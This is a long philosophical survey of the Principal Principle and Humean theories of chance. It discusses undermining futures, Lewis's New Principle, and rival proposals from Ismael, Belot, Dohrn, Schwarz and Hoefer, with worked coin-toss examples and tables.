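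In *The Principal Principle and Theories of Chance*, Haddock (2011) argues that, under standard assumptions about conditional probability, Lewis apparently needs to account for the chance of a theory of chance, and that the usual framework cannot do so adequately. Haddock's suggested remedy draws on Alan Hájek, who denies that a conditional probability is by definition a quotient of two unconditional ones. For example, the probability that a coin lands heads, given that someone tosses it fairly, is 1/2, even if there is no such thing as the probability that someone will toss it. If conditional probability is the basic notion, P(A given T) can have a value even when P(T) has none.

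This allows the values that the New Principle needs but does not determine them. The value is clear for an undermining future F, because T rules F out and so P(F given T) should be 0. But the New Principle also sets credence in heads on both of the first two tosses of the four-toss world at 1/6, given T. That figure came from dividing 1/16 by 6/16. Without a value for P(T), the chances of the sequences do not determine whether it should be 1/6 or, say, 1/4.

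A Humean has a simpler reply. Lewis took propositions to be sets of possible worlds. If simple frequentism is true and we consider only worlds with four tosses, the worlds where the chance of heads is 1/2 are exactly the worlds with two heads. "The chance of heads is 1/2" and "exactly two tosses land heads" are then the same proposition, so any function that gives the second a chance of 6/16 also gives T that chance. In *Unprincipled*, Belot (2024) builds a general framework on this idea. He treats a theory of chance as a rule that assigns probability functions to possible histories, and the proposition that a certain function gives the chances as the set of histories to which the rule assigns that function. Belot requires every function to give its own set a probability above zero, since otherwise some law of chance would imply that it had no chance of being the law.

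Joyce (2007), in *Epistemic Deference*, doubts that physics works like this. Quantum mechanics yields probabilities for outcomes once we describe a system's quantum state, so Joyce agrees that we treat it partly as an analyst in Hall's sense. But it yields no probability that quantum mechanics itself is false. Bhogal and Hicks, who quote the passage, add that this is unlikely to change unless physicists become very interested in philosophy.

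If "quantum mechanics is false" is the same proposition as a disjunction of possible histories, its probability follows from the probabilities of those histories, even if no physicist is interested in it. But the histories have to be complete. Bhogal and Hicks report Jenann Ismael's 2015 point that a chance function can assign a number to a sequence of events without assigning one to the proposition that nothing else ever happens. In the four-toss world, the sequence heads, heads, tails, tails has a chance of 1/16. Those four results alone do not make T true, because a fifth toss that landed heads would raise the frequency of heads to 3/5. T also requires that there be no fifth toss, and a theory of coin tossing doesn't assign a chance to that.

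In the four-toss world we stipulate the number of tosses, but Lewis's tritium example needs a theory that assigns chances to how many atoms will ever form as well as to when each decays. If the final theory of physics covers everything that happens until the end of the universe, T will have a chance. If it covers only how given systems develop, Joyce is right and the quotient is undefined. Bhogal and Hicks keep the New Principle but add the words "if defined". In their own proposal, people work out for themselves which futures are impossible and condition the chances on that.

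### Chances conditional on chances

Suppose that T does have a chance. Bhogal and Hicks object that the New Principle then conflicts with a principle that John Bigelow, John Collins and Robert Pargetter stated in 1993:

P(A given that the chance of A is x) = x

Conditioning the chances on a fact about the chances should not change them, but on simple frequentism it does. Before the first toss in the four-toss world, the chance of four heads is 1/16. Of the five possible theories, only T, which gives heads a chance of 1/2, yields that number, so the chance of four heads is 1/16 if and only if T is true. But conditioning on T changes the chance of four heads from 1/16 to 0.

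The New Principle works only if conditioning on the theory T changes some of the chances. Otherwise it would give the same answers as the old principle, and the contradiction would return. Bhogal and Hicks find it hard to imagine physicists creating a theory with this feature, or defining it in the language of quantum mechanics.

But physicists would not have to put it there. The chance function of the four-toss world is that of an ordinary fair coin. For any fair coin, in any world, the chance of heads on the first two of four tosses falls from 1/4 to 1/6 on the supposition that exactly two of the four land heads, and nobody finds this odd. The oddity comes from simple frequentism itself, which makes a statement about the coin's chance equivalent to that supposition.

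The seminar notes *The New Principle* bring out how little room a Humean has here. They consider the principle that the chances have no chance of being anything other than what they are, and compare it to S5, a system of modal logic in which whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Take a world whose whole history is one irregular sequence of 100 coin tosses. The argument then runs as follows:

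1. The chance of heads on each toss could have been 1/2, and it could have been 1/3.
2. On either supposition, this sequence has a positive chance.
3. If the chances have no chance of being different, then on the first supposition there is a positive chance that the sequence occurs and the chance of heads is 1/2. On the other, there is a positive chance that it occurs and the chance of heads is 1/3.
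4. Whatever has a positive chance is possible.
5. So there are two possible worlds with the same history and different chances.

Humean Supervenience rules out line 5. A Humean who accepts the other lines must therefore accept undermining, since the chances have some chance of being different. So the best-system account conflicts with Bigelow, Collins and Pargetter's principle whether or not one adopts the New Principle, and anyone who finds their principle obvious already had a reason to reject the account.

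### Parts and wholes

Bhogal and Hicks also object that the New Principle makes chances depend on whether a system is the whole universe. For example, if a theory gives each coin toss a 1/2 chance of landing heads, then the chance of ten million heads in a row, given that theory, is zero if those tosses would make up all of history but positive if there are enough other tosses.

Physicists care whether a system is isolated, meaning that nothing outside affects it, but they don't normally care whether this is because its surroundings are far away or because it has none. They test theories on small isolated systems and then apply them to the whole universe. Bhogal and Hicks think this practice would be at risk if the theory treated the two kinds of isolation differently.

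We can put numbers on the difference. Suppose that four tosses are either all the tosses in history, so that T requires two heads, or the first four of 1,000, so that T requires 500 heads:

| Result | Chance | Chance given T, if there are only four tosses | Chance given T, if there are 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first two tosses | 0.25 | 0.1667 | 0.2497 |
| Heads on all four tosses | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0621 |

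The unconditional chances are the same for the part and for the whole. A physicist who discovers them in a laboratory can apply them to the universe without adjustment. Only the conditional chances differ, because T contains different information in the two worlds. The objection would be much more serious if someone proposed that the conditional chances were the real ones.

### A function that obeys the old principle perfectly

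Arntzenius and Hall (2003), in *On what we know about chance*, reject that proposal. Lewis had settled for something that comes close to playing the role of chance, but Arntzenius and Hall show that he conceded too much. If the New Principle is correct, the function P*, where P*(A) = P(A given T), plays the role perfectly.

Strictly, the old principle for P* should condition on the proposition that P* gives the chances, rather than on T. But if no two of the original theories lead to the same P*, that proposition and T are true in exactly the same worlds.

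In the four-toss world, if a "fair" coin lands heads on the first toss, P* for heads on the next is only 1/3. This looks even stranger if we spread the tosses out in space. Suppose four people on four distant planets each toss a coin, and these are the only tosses in history. Although no force or signal connects the coins, P* for any two both landing heads is 1/6, rather than the 1/4 it would be if the tosses were independent. If one person tosses slightly before the others and gets heads, P* for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 on the other three planets at once.

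In a world with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, heads on the first toss would lower the P* of heads on the second only to 499/999, or about 0.4995. The strange behaviour persists in a large world, but it is hard to notice.

Arntzenius and Hall conclude that quantities like this do not deserve to be called chances, although they fit Lewis's definition of the role exactly. So the definition must leave something out. We know much more about chance than how it should guide belief. For instance, we expect similar coins, tossed in similar ways, to have similar chances of landing heads. This counts against Lewis's claim that the Principal Principle captures all we know about chance, but it also makes his imperfect chances easier to defend. If guiding belief is only one part of the role, P may fill the whole role better than P*, even though P* guides belief better.

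Belot prefers the conditioned function. A chance function is modest (Belot's word is "improper") if it gives some chance that it is not the true chance function, and immodest ("proper") if it gives no chance of that. He doubts that it makes sense to assert a modest theory. Suppose that history is a sequence of 0s and 1s, and that a fair-coin function gives the chances in exactly those worlds whose sequence begins with 1. Someone who asserts that this function gives the chances implies that the first digit will be 1, and also that it has only a 50% chance of being 1. Belot compares this to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "it is raining, but I don't believe it". He would interpret the speaker as clumsily asserting the conditioned function.

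That is a natural reading of his example, where the theory reveals the result of a particular event. It is less natural in the four-toss world, because it implies that someone there who calls the coin fair means that its tosses behave like tickets drawn from an urn without replacement, which hardly anyone means by "fair".

Belot also proves that, when a modest theory has only countably many laws (few enough to number 1, 2, 3 and so on), a credence function satisfies the New Principle for that theory if and only if it satisfies the old principle for the conditioned theory. The choice between P and P* therefore makes no difference to what anyone should believe about events, so we have to choose between them by the other things we expect of chance.

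### Combining credences with modest chances

So far we have taken for granted that some credence function can satisfy these rules. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, point out that philosophers discussed the Principal Principle for decades with hardly anyone checking this. Their results concern the old principle, in a version that leaves out admissible evidence:

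C(A given that ch is the chance function) = ch(A)

The few people who had studied this question seemed to disagree. Richard Pettigrew proved that credences can satisfy this rule only if every chance function is immodest. To see why, let A be the proposition that ch is the chance function. The left side is then 1, so ch must give A a chance of 1. Others had proved that any credences can be combined with any chance functions.

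Wroński and colleagues reconcile the two. They start with a person's credences about ordinary events and a countable list of chance functions for the same events. They then ask whether the person could satisfy the rule by adding credences about which function gives the chances, without changing the credences about events. They consider probability spaces in which every event is built up from basic possibilities. In these spaces, the person can do this if and only if, for each chance function ch, there is a positive number c such that c × ch(A) is smaller than the credence in A for every event A, except where both are zero. If there are only finitely many possibilities, this just means that the person must give some credence to every event to which ch gives some chance.

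In their example, a person has credences of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 in three possibilities, a, b and c. One chance function gives each possibility 1/3, and a second gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A line 21 centimetres long can represent the credences, with 3 centimetres for a, 6 for b and 12 for c. One centimetre of each part is red. The red portion stands for the proposition that the first function gives the chances, and each possibility takes up a third of it, as the rule requires. Of the rest, 1 centimetre of a, 2 of b and 1 of c are blue, in the right proportions for the second function.

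Only 7 of the 21 centimetres are coloured, so the person has a credence of 2/3 that neither function gives the chances. Some remainder is unavoidable here, because both functions assign *a* a chance of at least 1/4. Someone certain that one of them was correct would need a credence of at least 1/4 in *a*, and this person's is 1/7. The theorem does not guarantee that your credences will fit a list of chance functions that you believe to be complete.

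A Humean can't use the theorem to save the old principle. The coloured areas are new propositions, to which the chance functions assign no numbers, and the events don't determine which of them is true. In the four-toss world, someone who gives each of the 16 sequences a credence of 1/16 meets the condition. But to satisfy the rule, they must give part of their credence in four heads to cases where the chance of heads is 1/2. For a simple frequentist there are no such cases, because T is already one of the original propositions, that exactly two tosses land heads, and so Pettigrew's proof applies. The theorem would suit someone who agrees with Joyce that chance functions don't cover statements about chance, and who also thinks the facts about chance go beyond the facts about outcomes.

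Wroński and colleagues have a separate reason for leaving out admissible evidence. Philosophers often assume that such evidence must make no difference to your credence in A once you know the chance of A. Suppose A is the proposition that a fair die lands on 4 or 5. Learning that it landed on an odd number leaves the probability of A at 1/3. But if you reroll every 6, so that there are five equally likely results, only trivial news that rules nothing out leaves the probability of A unchanged. The same is true whenever the number of equally likely possibilities is prime. You could therefore have admissible evidence about some proposition if there were 4,482 possibilities, but not if there were 4,481 or 4,483. The New Principle avoids this problem because it has no admissibility condition.

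### Infinite histories and computable credences

Belot's main results also concern the old principle without additional evidence. He assumes that histories are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and that credences are ordinary real numbers that obey the standard rules of probability, including the one for adding up infinitely many exclusive alternatives. Under these assumptions, some credence function satisfies the principle for a theory of chance if and only if all the theory's laws are immodest and there are only countably many of them. There can be only countably many because credence conditional on a law requires positive credence in that law. The laws exclude one another, so at most ten can have a credence of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on.

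A chance function can easily be immodest when histories are infinite, because the chance is 1 that the frequency approaches the right value in the long run. *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (2025) derives the Principal Principle in such a setting. The derivation assumes that the laws exclude infinite sequences without the right random pattern but permit every finite beginning, and that credences don't depend on the order of results.

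A bigger obstacle is that frequentism allows uncountably many laws, one for every frequency between 0 and 1. One could keep only the computable frequencies, those that a program could calculate to any number of digits. This restriction suits the best-system account, since a law that nobody could state in finite terms would be a poor summary. Suitable credences then exist, but Belot proves that no program could calculate them.

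The proof is easiest to follow for a toy version of the best-system account. In this version, any computable sequence (one that a program could generate) has a deterministic law that predicts every digit. Any other sequence with a computable frequency has a coin-tossing law. Suppose a computable credence function satisfied the principle for this theory. It would have to give positive credence to each computable sequence. As the digits of such a sequence came in, rival hypotheses would lose credence, and credence in the correct next digit would approach 1. We could therefore turn the credence function into a program that, for every computable sequence, predicted every digit correctly from some point on.

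Hilary Putnam showed that no program can predict every computable sequence of digits. For any program that predicts digits, we can construct a sequence by running the program and writing down the opposite of its prediction at each step. This sequence is computable, and the program gets every digit of it wrong.

Belot also considers a weaker requirement, that credence in the next digit should almost certainly approach its chance as evidence accumulates. For frequentism, this requirement is met by a rule associated with Laplace, which assigns a credence of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next digit being 0 after k zeros in n digits. Putnam's argument rules out meeting even this weaker requirement for the toy best-system theory.

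| Theory of chance | Can any credences satisfy the old principle? | Can computable credences satisfy it? | Can computable credences meet the weaker requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentism, any frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Frequentism, computable frequencies only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Toy best-system theory | Yes | No | No |

Moving to the New Principle does not help in general, because Belot constructs a modest theory for which anyone whose credences satisfy the New Principle must give positive credence to every computable sequence. Hájek's idea of basic conditional probabilities doesn't help much either. It gives people fallback credences for evidence to which they had given zero credence, but in Belot's setting every finite run of digits has positive credence from the start, so nobody would ever use the fallback credences.

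How much this matters depends on whether reasonable credences must be computable. Belot thinks a standard of rationality for finite beings should not require what no finite being or machine could do, but one could treat the Principal Principle as an ideal that people can only approximate. A Humean could also recognize fewer laws. If one program can list and calculate all the laws of an immodest theory, and at least one of those laws gives every finite run of digits a positive chance, computable credences can satisfy the old principle. Belot does not think that non-Humeans escape these difficulties, though he leaves their theories aside.

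In finite worlds the New Principle is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Belot credits Dmitri Gallow with noticing that a person can obey it and still never learn from experience. For example, a person might give each of the 16 sequences in the four-toss world a credence of 1/16. Conditional on exactly two tosses landing heads, each of the six remaining sequences has a credence of 1/6, as the New Principle requires, and the principle is also satisfied for the other theories. If the first three tosses land heads, only two sequences are left, each with a credence of 1/2. The initial chance of heads was 1 if the last toss lands heads and 3/4 if it lands tails, so the person is certain that it was at least 3/4 but still gives heads on the last toss a credence of only 1/2.

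Someone who began with a credence of 1/5 in each of the five theories and also obeyed the New Principle would now give heads a credence of 4/5. The New Principle doesn't favour either of them. In a world of a million tosses, it would allow a person who had seen 999,999 heads in a row to have a credence of 1/2 in heads on the last toss. Lewis could say that such a person violates some other requirement of reason, since he never claimed that the rule for chance was the only one. But then that requirement, rather than the New Principle, would make a long run of heads a reason to expect another head.

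## Can chance guide belief without conditioning on the theory?

A chance theory T needs a chance of its own only because the New Principle conditions on it. Lewis's formula for the old principle also included T, but when he put the principle into words, he said only that someone who knows the chance of an event should believe to that degree that it will happen. In *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug*, Jenann Ismael argues that the verbal version was right and that including T in the formula causes the contradiction.

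### Ismael's General Recipe

Ismael distinguishes using a theory from asking whether it is true. Someone who uses a chance theory applies it to history and adopts the chances it gives. The theory then works like a rule of inference, which doesn't have to appear among the premises. Someone who asks which theory is true divides their credence among several. The derivation requires a person to take the chance of an undermining future from T while also supposing that T is true. According to Ismael, nobody is ever in that position, because part of the pattern that makes T true lies in the future.

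Her replacement, the General Recipe, is an average:

C(A) = Σ C(T) × P_T(A)

The sum is over every chance theory T that your evidence leaves open, and P_T(A) is the chance that T gives A after history so far. *In Defense of IP* (Ismael 2015) compares this to consulting several weather stations. Suppose three stations put the chance of rain at 30%, 50% and 80%, and your credences that each is the one to trust are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Your credence in rain should then be (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.46.

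The weights should reflect how well each theory has matched the observed frequencies. Ismael does not say exactly how, but no theory should get a weight of zero unless the evidence rules it out. She thinks ignorance of the future is no obstacle. An investor can know what makes a stock a good pick, and have evidence about which stocks are, without being certain of any until later.

Ismael's formula is almost the same as Roberts's averaging rule. Roberts accepted that his rule leads to contradictions in situations that people never encounter. Ismael compares his rule to the advice to keep up with traffic and never speed, which works until the traffic exceeds the speed limit. She believes her own rule doesn't need the defense Roberts gave his.

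### Testing the recipe

In the four-toss world, the recipe fails in the same way as Roberts's rule. For a simple frequentist, "all four tosses land heads" and "the chance of heads is 1" are the same proposition, so they must get the same credence. But under the recipe, every other theory that allows four heads adds to the credence in four heads. The recipe therefore rules out any credence in a theory on which the tosses are chancy.

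One can see why by applying the recipe over and over. Start with a credence of 1/5 in each theory, use the recipe to work out a credence in each possible number of heads, treat the results as new credences in the matching theories, and repeat:

| Times applied | Chance is 0 | Chance is 1/4 | Chance is 1/2 | Chance is 3/4 | Chance is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
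| 1 | 0.277 | 0.144 | 0.159 | 0.144 | 0.277 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.107 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.483 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.483 |
| 20 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.499 |

Credences obey the recipe only if applying it leaves them unchanged, which requires the middle columns to have no credence. The theory that the chance is 1 gives all its probability to four heads, which would make that theory true. The theory that the chance is 0 does the same with four tails. Mathematicians call these two theories absorbing states, because a process can enter them but never leave. The other three theories all give some probability to both four heads and four tails, so each application of the recipe moves some of their credence to the absorbing states. The same arithmetic describes a gene variant in a small population, which chance alone eventually spreads to every member or eliminates.

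More tosses don't help. Suppose there are N tosses, and a theory gives each an independent chance h of landing heads. The frequency of heads, f, has an average of h and a variance of h(1 − h)/N, so the average value of f(1 − f) is

(1 − 1/N) × h(1 − h)

Under simple frequentism, f is the chance of heads. The recipe therefore requires the average of h(1 − h) over all the theories, weighted by your credence in each, to equal (1 − 1/N) times itself. That average must be zero, and h(1 − h) is zero only when h is 0 or 1.

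A best system that rounds the frequency has the same problem if the chance of heads would be 1 in a world where every toss lands heads. A fair coin has only a tiny chance of landing heads every time in a long history, but an exact rule does not allow even that much probability to be lost.

If no theory gives itself a chance of 1, there are no absorbing states and the recipe can be satisfied, but there are other problems. In *Chance Debugged*, Dohrn (2021) discusses an example of Carl Hoefer's in which 15 of the first 30 tosses have landed heads and ten tosses remain. The chance of heads on each toss is 1/3 if none of the last ten land heads, 2/3 if all of them do, and 1/2 otherwise. Only one set of weights satisfies the recipe here: about 99.8% for the theory that the chance is 1/2, and about 0.1% for each of the others. Ismael, however, said that the weights must come from a separate source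 and that reasonable people may choose different ones.

These weights also stop matching the recipe when new evidence comes in. If the next toss lands heads, standard updating raises credence in the theory that the chance is 2/3 to 0.1984%. The recipe, applied afresh with nine tosses to go, requires 0.2001%. The difference is tiny, but someone who followed the recipe exactly before the toss cannot both update in the standard way and follow the recipe afterwards.

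### A sequence and a total history

Richard Pettigrew raised problems of this sort for the recipe, and Ismael replied that they arise only if chance functions assign chances to claims about which chance function is correct. She restricted the recipe to functions that cover only physical events. Pettigrew thought Humeans could not accept this restriction, because they measure a theory's fit by the chance it gives to the entire history of the world, and that history settles which theory is true.

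Ismael answers by distinguishing a sequence of events from the claim that the sequence is all of history. Quantum mechanics may assign a chance to every photon passing a certain filter over any finite period, but it doesn't assign a chance to there being no more photons after that. Only a total history can make a Humean chance theory true, so the theory itself has no defined chance.

This is a good reason to doubt that T always has a chance, but it does not rebut the test. The test applied the recipe to four heads, an ordinary sequence with an ordinary chance, and never used a chance for T or for there being no fifth toss. It did assume that the person was certain there would be no fifth toss. Ismael has a better defence here, because that certainty looks like information from the future, which she allows to override the chances.

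The defence assumes that nobody could learn the length of history by ordinary means. Briggs points out that the laws, together with past events, might imply that the universe has at most a certain size. A Humean can't rule this out without further argument.

The recipe can still fail even if you are uncertain how long history is. Suppose you think it equally likely that there will be four tosses in total and that there will be 1,000. In each case, you consider every possible number of heads equally likely, and every order of the results equally likely given that number. Your credence that the first two tosses both land heads is then exactly 1/3. Following the recipe, you would average h² over the possible chances and get about 0.354.

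If your credences ignore order in this way, the recipe's answer for two heads is too high by the average of h(1 − h)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of tosses. This error is about 0.042 for the four-toss possibility taken alone and about 0.0002 for 1,000 tosses. It is zero only if you give no credence to any finite history with both heads and tails. So the recipe can be exact for someone who is certain that the tosses will go on for ever. For everyone else it is an approximation, like the old principle, and usually a very good one.

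The New Principle also leads to an average when the theory is unknown, and Ismael, in *The Tension in Humeanism*, restates the recipe in just that form, with each chance conditional on its own theory:

C(A) = Σ C(T) × P_T(A given T)

This version passes the test, because the chance of four heads, given that the chance of heads is 1/2, is 0. But it is equivalent to the New Principle. When we apply it to the conjunction of A with one particular theory, T, every other theory contributes nothing, because no two of the theories can both be true. That leaves C(A and T) = C(T) × P_T(A given T), and dividing by C(T) gives the New Principle. So this version again conditions on T, which requires T to have a chance.

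Ismael has since become less confident in Humean chance for a different reason. In *Humean Disillusion* (2023), she says she now prefers a principle of Pettigrew's to the original recipe, and argues that an open-ended mosaic would prevent us from learning the chances at all, because for any chance theory, any finite record could be part of a larger mosaic that supports it. She compares our position to that of someone who sees a patch of an array of integers, with no known limits, and has to guess the sum of the whole array.

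Barry Loewer and David Albert replied, in conversation with Ismael, that this is just the problem of induction, and that reasonable initial credences favour worlds in which the observed part resembles the whole. Ismael thinks a Humean has no right to favour such worlds, since they are a small minority of the possible mosaics. But knowing the size of the mosaic would hardly help. In a world of a million tosses, someone who gives every sequence the same credence and then sees 100 heads in a row can rule out chances of heads below 1 in 10,000, but will still expect about half of the remaining tosses to land heads. They need credences that favour some patterns over others, whether or not they know how many tosses there will be.

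In *On Chance (or, Why I am Only a Half-Humean)*, Ismael gives up the attempt to reduce chances to the mosaic. A best system that gives heads a 50% chance allows a history of nothing but heads, and she takes this to show that a statement about chance has more content than any description of what actually happens. She still accepts the Humean view of what exists, and explains the extra content by the role of chance in guiding belief.

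### Believing a chance theory

A follower of the General Recipe is, in Ismael's words, "an inveterate fence-sitter". One might object that people can sometimes rationally believe a chance theory. After a century of measurements, for example, a physicist is surely entitled to believe that nuclear decay is random and follows an exponential law.

Ismael could reply that such a belief is strong but not certain, since the physicist may have a credence of 0.999 in the theory and leave the rest for its rivals. But the problem arises even without certainty. In the four-toss world, the recipe rules out even a 1% credence in the theory that the chance is 1/2. And as long as that theory has any positive credence, one can ask what to expect supposing it is true.

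Briggs's objection to Roberts applies here too, since one can't use Bayes' theorem to adjust the recipe's weights without conditioning on the theories. The conditional credences this requires can't always equal the chances, and Hoefer's restriction of the old principle doesn't supply them consistently either. Ismael leaves them unspecified, so people following the recipe must weigh theories by their track records without a rule for how to count a success.

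### Chances relative to a perspective

Dohrn also wants people to give undermining futures a positive credence, but changes what the chances depend on. On this view, a chance is always relative to a perspective, which consists of all the facts up to some moment. (In relativistic physics, it would be all the facts from which light could have reached a certain point.) The perspective is a part of the mosaic, so it doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The chances relative to a perspective are those given by the best system for that part alone.

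Lewis's measure of fit is unsuitable here because everything in the perspective has already happened and so has a chance of 0 or 1. Dohrn instead compares each system with the frequencies so far and weighs how closely it matches them against its simplicity and strength.

In Hoefer's example, the record of 15 heads in 30 tosses makes the present chance of heads 1/2. The chance that none of the next ten tosses lands heads is therefore 1/1,024, and your credence should be the same. If that happens, the chance of heads from the new perspective is 1/3. This doesn't make the earlier chance false, since that chance was relative to the first 30 tosses. No future can undermine chances of this kind, so the contradiction disappears.

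Lewis rejected a similar view, on which the past alone fixes the chances, partly because the earliest moments of a world have too little history behind them to fix chances. Dohrn allows chances to be indeterminate when no system is clearly best. To show that our perspective is rich enough to have a best system, Dohrn imagines a universe like ours that is about to collapse. Its whole history would be little longer than ours is now, and if Lewis is right, it would still have a best system.

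The main problem concerns how people should change their minds. Suppose an eleventh toss is still to come in Hoefer's example. From the first perspective, ten tails have a chance of 1/1,024, and ten tails followed by a head have a chance of 1/2,048. If your credences match these chances, your credence in a head on the eleventh toss, given ten tails, is 1/2. But if you then see the ten tails, your credence from the new perspective should be 1/3, even though you have learned only what you had already supposed.

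This could cost you money. Before the ten tosses, you would consider 50p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the eleventh toss lands heads, with a refund unless the first ten all land tails. After ten tails, you would be willing to sell the ticket for 34p. You would then lose 16p however the eleventh toss lands, and you could have worked out in advance that ten tails would lead to this loss.

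Dohrn accepts that the usual method of updating works only over intervals that are short compared with the record so far. After a longer interval, one should count the frequencies again and work out a new best system. Because billions of years of decays have already occurred, a serious conflict would be extremely rare. But on Dohrn's account, the longer the future period people reason about, the less they can rely on conditional credences.

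### Chances only for local events

Schwarz, in *Are recalcitrant worlds less probable?*, suggests that the whole mosaic may fix the chances without having a chance itself. Lewis assumed that chance functions assign probabilities to entire histories, but Schwarz doubts that science needs them to. Chance functions would then cover only local events, which goes further than Ismael's point that a sequence may not be all of history. Schwarz's main motive is a separate worry about how much credence the New Principle gives to different histories that share a best system.

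Some scientific theories seem to work this way. Schwarz noted in 2014 that certain equations for random processes directly specify only the probabilities of moving from one state to another. If a world has no first state, there may be no way to combine these probabilities into a probability for its whole history.

We would then need another way to measure fit, and Schwarz mentions the chi-squared test from statistics. For each kind of outcome, we square the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divide by the expected number, then add up the results. For 517 heads in 1,000 tosses of a supposedly fair coin, this gives 17²/500 + 17²/500, or about 1.2, which is no reason to prefer another value for the chance of heads. For 517,000 heads in a million tosses, it gives 1,156, a very bad fit. With this test, we can check whether the chances match the frequencies without assigning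 a probability to the entire sequence.

If chances are local, the flood of short-lived tritium that Lewis imagined may have no chance, and the derivation can't start from it. T has no chance either, so the New Principle is unavailable. Schwarz therefore returns to the old principle as an approximation:

C(e given T) ≈ P(e)

Here e is any event that the chance function covers. The approximation is necessary because T can still carry some information about local events, as it does about the last toss in the four-toss world. So Schwarz's version needs a world with a long history, as Lewis's defence of the old principle did.

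It works well in such a world. If T fixes the exact number of heads, we can even calculate the small correction without assigning T a chance, by giving every order of the results equal credence. But if the best system rounds the frequency, T allows a range of totals. The chances determine how to divide credence among those totals under the New Principle, but not on Schwarz's proposal.

It is also unclear which events count as local. If two independent tosses have a joint chance, then seemingly so do three, or a million, since the rule of multiplying the separate chances has no natural stopping point short of the whole sequence. Schwarz could leave the boundary vague, because the old principle becomes less accurate gradually as an event takes up more of history. But a physicist calculates the chance of a million decays in a row by the same rule as for two, and nothing in the physics determines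 when the result stops being a chance.

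## Can something have a positive chance if the chances rule it out?

Lewis derived his contradiction from a rule about what people should believe, and the best-known repairs change that rule. But undermining is strange even without that rule. On the best-system account, a fair coin can have some chance of landing heads on every toss in history, although no possible world contains both that history and a fair coin. Some philosophers think this alone counts against the account, because whatever has a chance of happening must be able to happen.

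### Chance and possibility

Bigelow, Collins and Pargetter made this idea precise in 1993 and called it the Basic Chance Principle. If A has a chance x greater than zero at some time, then there is a possible world in which

- A is true,
- history up to that time is the same as in the actual world, and
- the chance of A at that time is also x.

The first condition alone would be too weak, because a two-headed coin landing heads in some possible world doesn't show that an ordinary coin can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their paper's argument that a possible future must "ground" the positive chance, and that it can do so only if it belongs to a world with our history in which A has the same chance.

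Jonathan Schaffer proposed a stronger version, the Realization Principle, in 2007. According to Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, it changes the third condition to require the same laws as in the actual world. If laws and history together fix the chances, as Lewis thought, any world that meets this condition also gives A the same chance. Schaffer used the principle to argue that a deterministic world has no chances between 0 and 1. If the laws and the past guarantee that a coin will land heads, it lands heads in every world with those laws and that past, so the chance of tails is 0.

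Bhogal and Hicks use their world of ten million coin tosses, about half of which land heads, to show how the best-system account violates both principles:

1. The best system gives heads a chance of 1/2 on each independent toss. Before the first toss, the chance that all ten million land heads is therefore about 1 in 10^3,010,300.
2. By the Basic Chance Principle, there is a possible world in which all ten million land heads and in which this had the same tiny chance.
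3. But in a world with ten million heads and little else, the best system gives heads a chance of 1, or close to it. The chance of ten million heads is then far greater than 1 in 10^3,010,300.
4. So the world that the principle requires does not exist. Nor does the one that Schaffer's principle requires, since ten million heads would have changed the law about coins.

A single toss can be enough to undermine the chances. In the four-toss world, after heads, heads, tails, the chance of another head is 1/2. But that head occurs only if the full history is heads, heads, tails, heads, and in that history its chance was 3/4.

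The Basic Chance Principle holds for most propositions, however. Before the first toss, 65,535 propositions have a positive chance, one for each non-empty set of the 16 possible sequences. The principle fails only for the 1,023 that include no sequence with exactly two heads. It holds for "The first toss lands heads", because that proposition is true in some worlds where the chance of heads is 1/2.

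### Lewis's reply

Lewis thought undermining was merely peculiar. An undermining future is possible in itself, but it has no chance of happening while the present chances are what they actually are.

He could therefore accept the weaker principle that anything with a positive chance is possible. Salmón (2019) rejects even this in *Impossible Odds*, arguing that some metaphysically impossible things have a positive chance, and that chance is objective but also largely epistemic, or concerned with knowledge. But undermining futures are not metaphysically impossible, since a coin can land heads ten million times.

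The Basic Chance Principle is harder to give up than this suggests. Bigelow, Collins and Pargetter regarded it as part of what we mean by chance, and used it to argue against Humeanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has more direct intuitive support than Humeanism does. But the ordinary thought behind it may be vaguer than the principle. Antony Eagle connects chance with what can happen, in the sense of "can" that describes abilities, and this version conflicts less obviously with Humeanism. Someone might accept that a fair coin can land heads on each toss without having any view about what the chances would have been if it always did.

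### The cost to independence

A Humean could also keep the Basic Chance Principle by giving every undermining future a chance of zero. In *Undermined*, Belot (2016) argues that Humeans have to do something like this, and that doing so distorts the probabilities in the physical theories they set out to interpret.

Belot's example is a world that lasts ten days, with one chance event each day that we can think of as a coin toss. The theory that heads has a chance of 1/2 gives each of the 1,024 possible histories a chance of 1/1,024. But for a simple frequentist, only the 252 histories with five heads are compatible with that theory. If the other 772 get a chance of zero, the remaining chances must rise to 1/252 each, and the tosses are no longer independent:

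| Results so far | Chance of heads next, original theory | Chance of heads next, after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One head | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Four heads | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Five heads | 1/2 | 0 |

The revised chances are those of the function P*, which Arntzenius and Hall thought too strange to be chance. Belot argues that best-system accounts and infinite worlds have similar problems, and takes this as a reason to reconsider accounts that don't reduce chance to events.

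Hoefer (2018) replies in *“Undermined” Undermined* that Humeans don't need to revise anything. An undermining future F has zero chance given both the history so far, H, and the chance theory, T, but this doesn't make P(F given H) zero unless T already has a chance of 1 given H. For example, six heads in the first six tosses have a chance of 1/64 in the ten-day world, and a chance of zero given T. Someone who knows T can infer that the six heads won't come up, but the inference doesn't change their chance.

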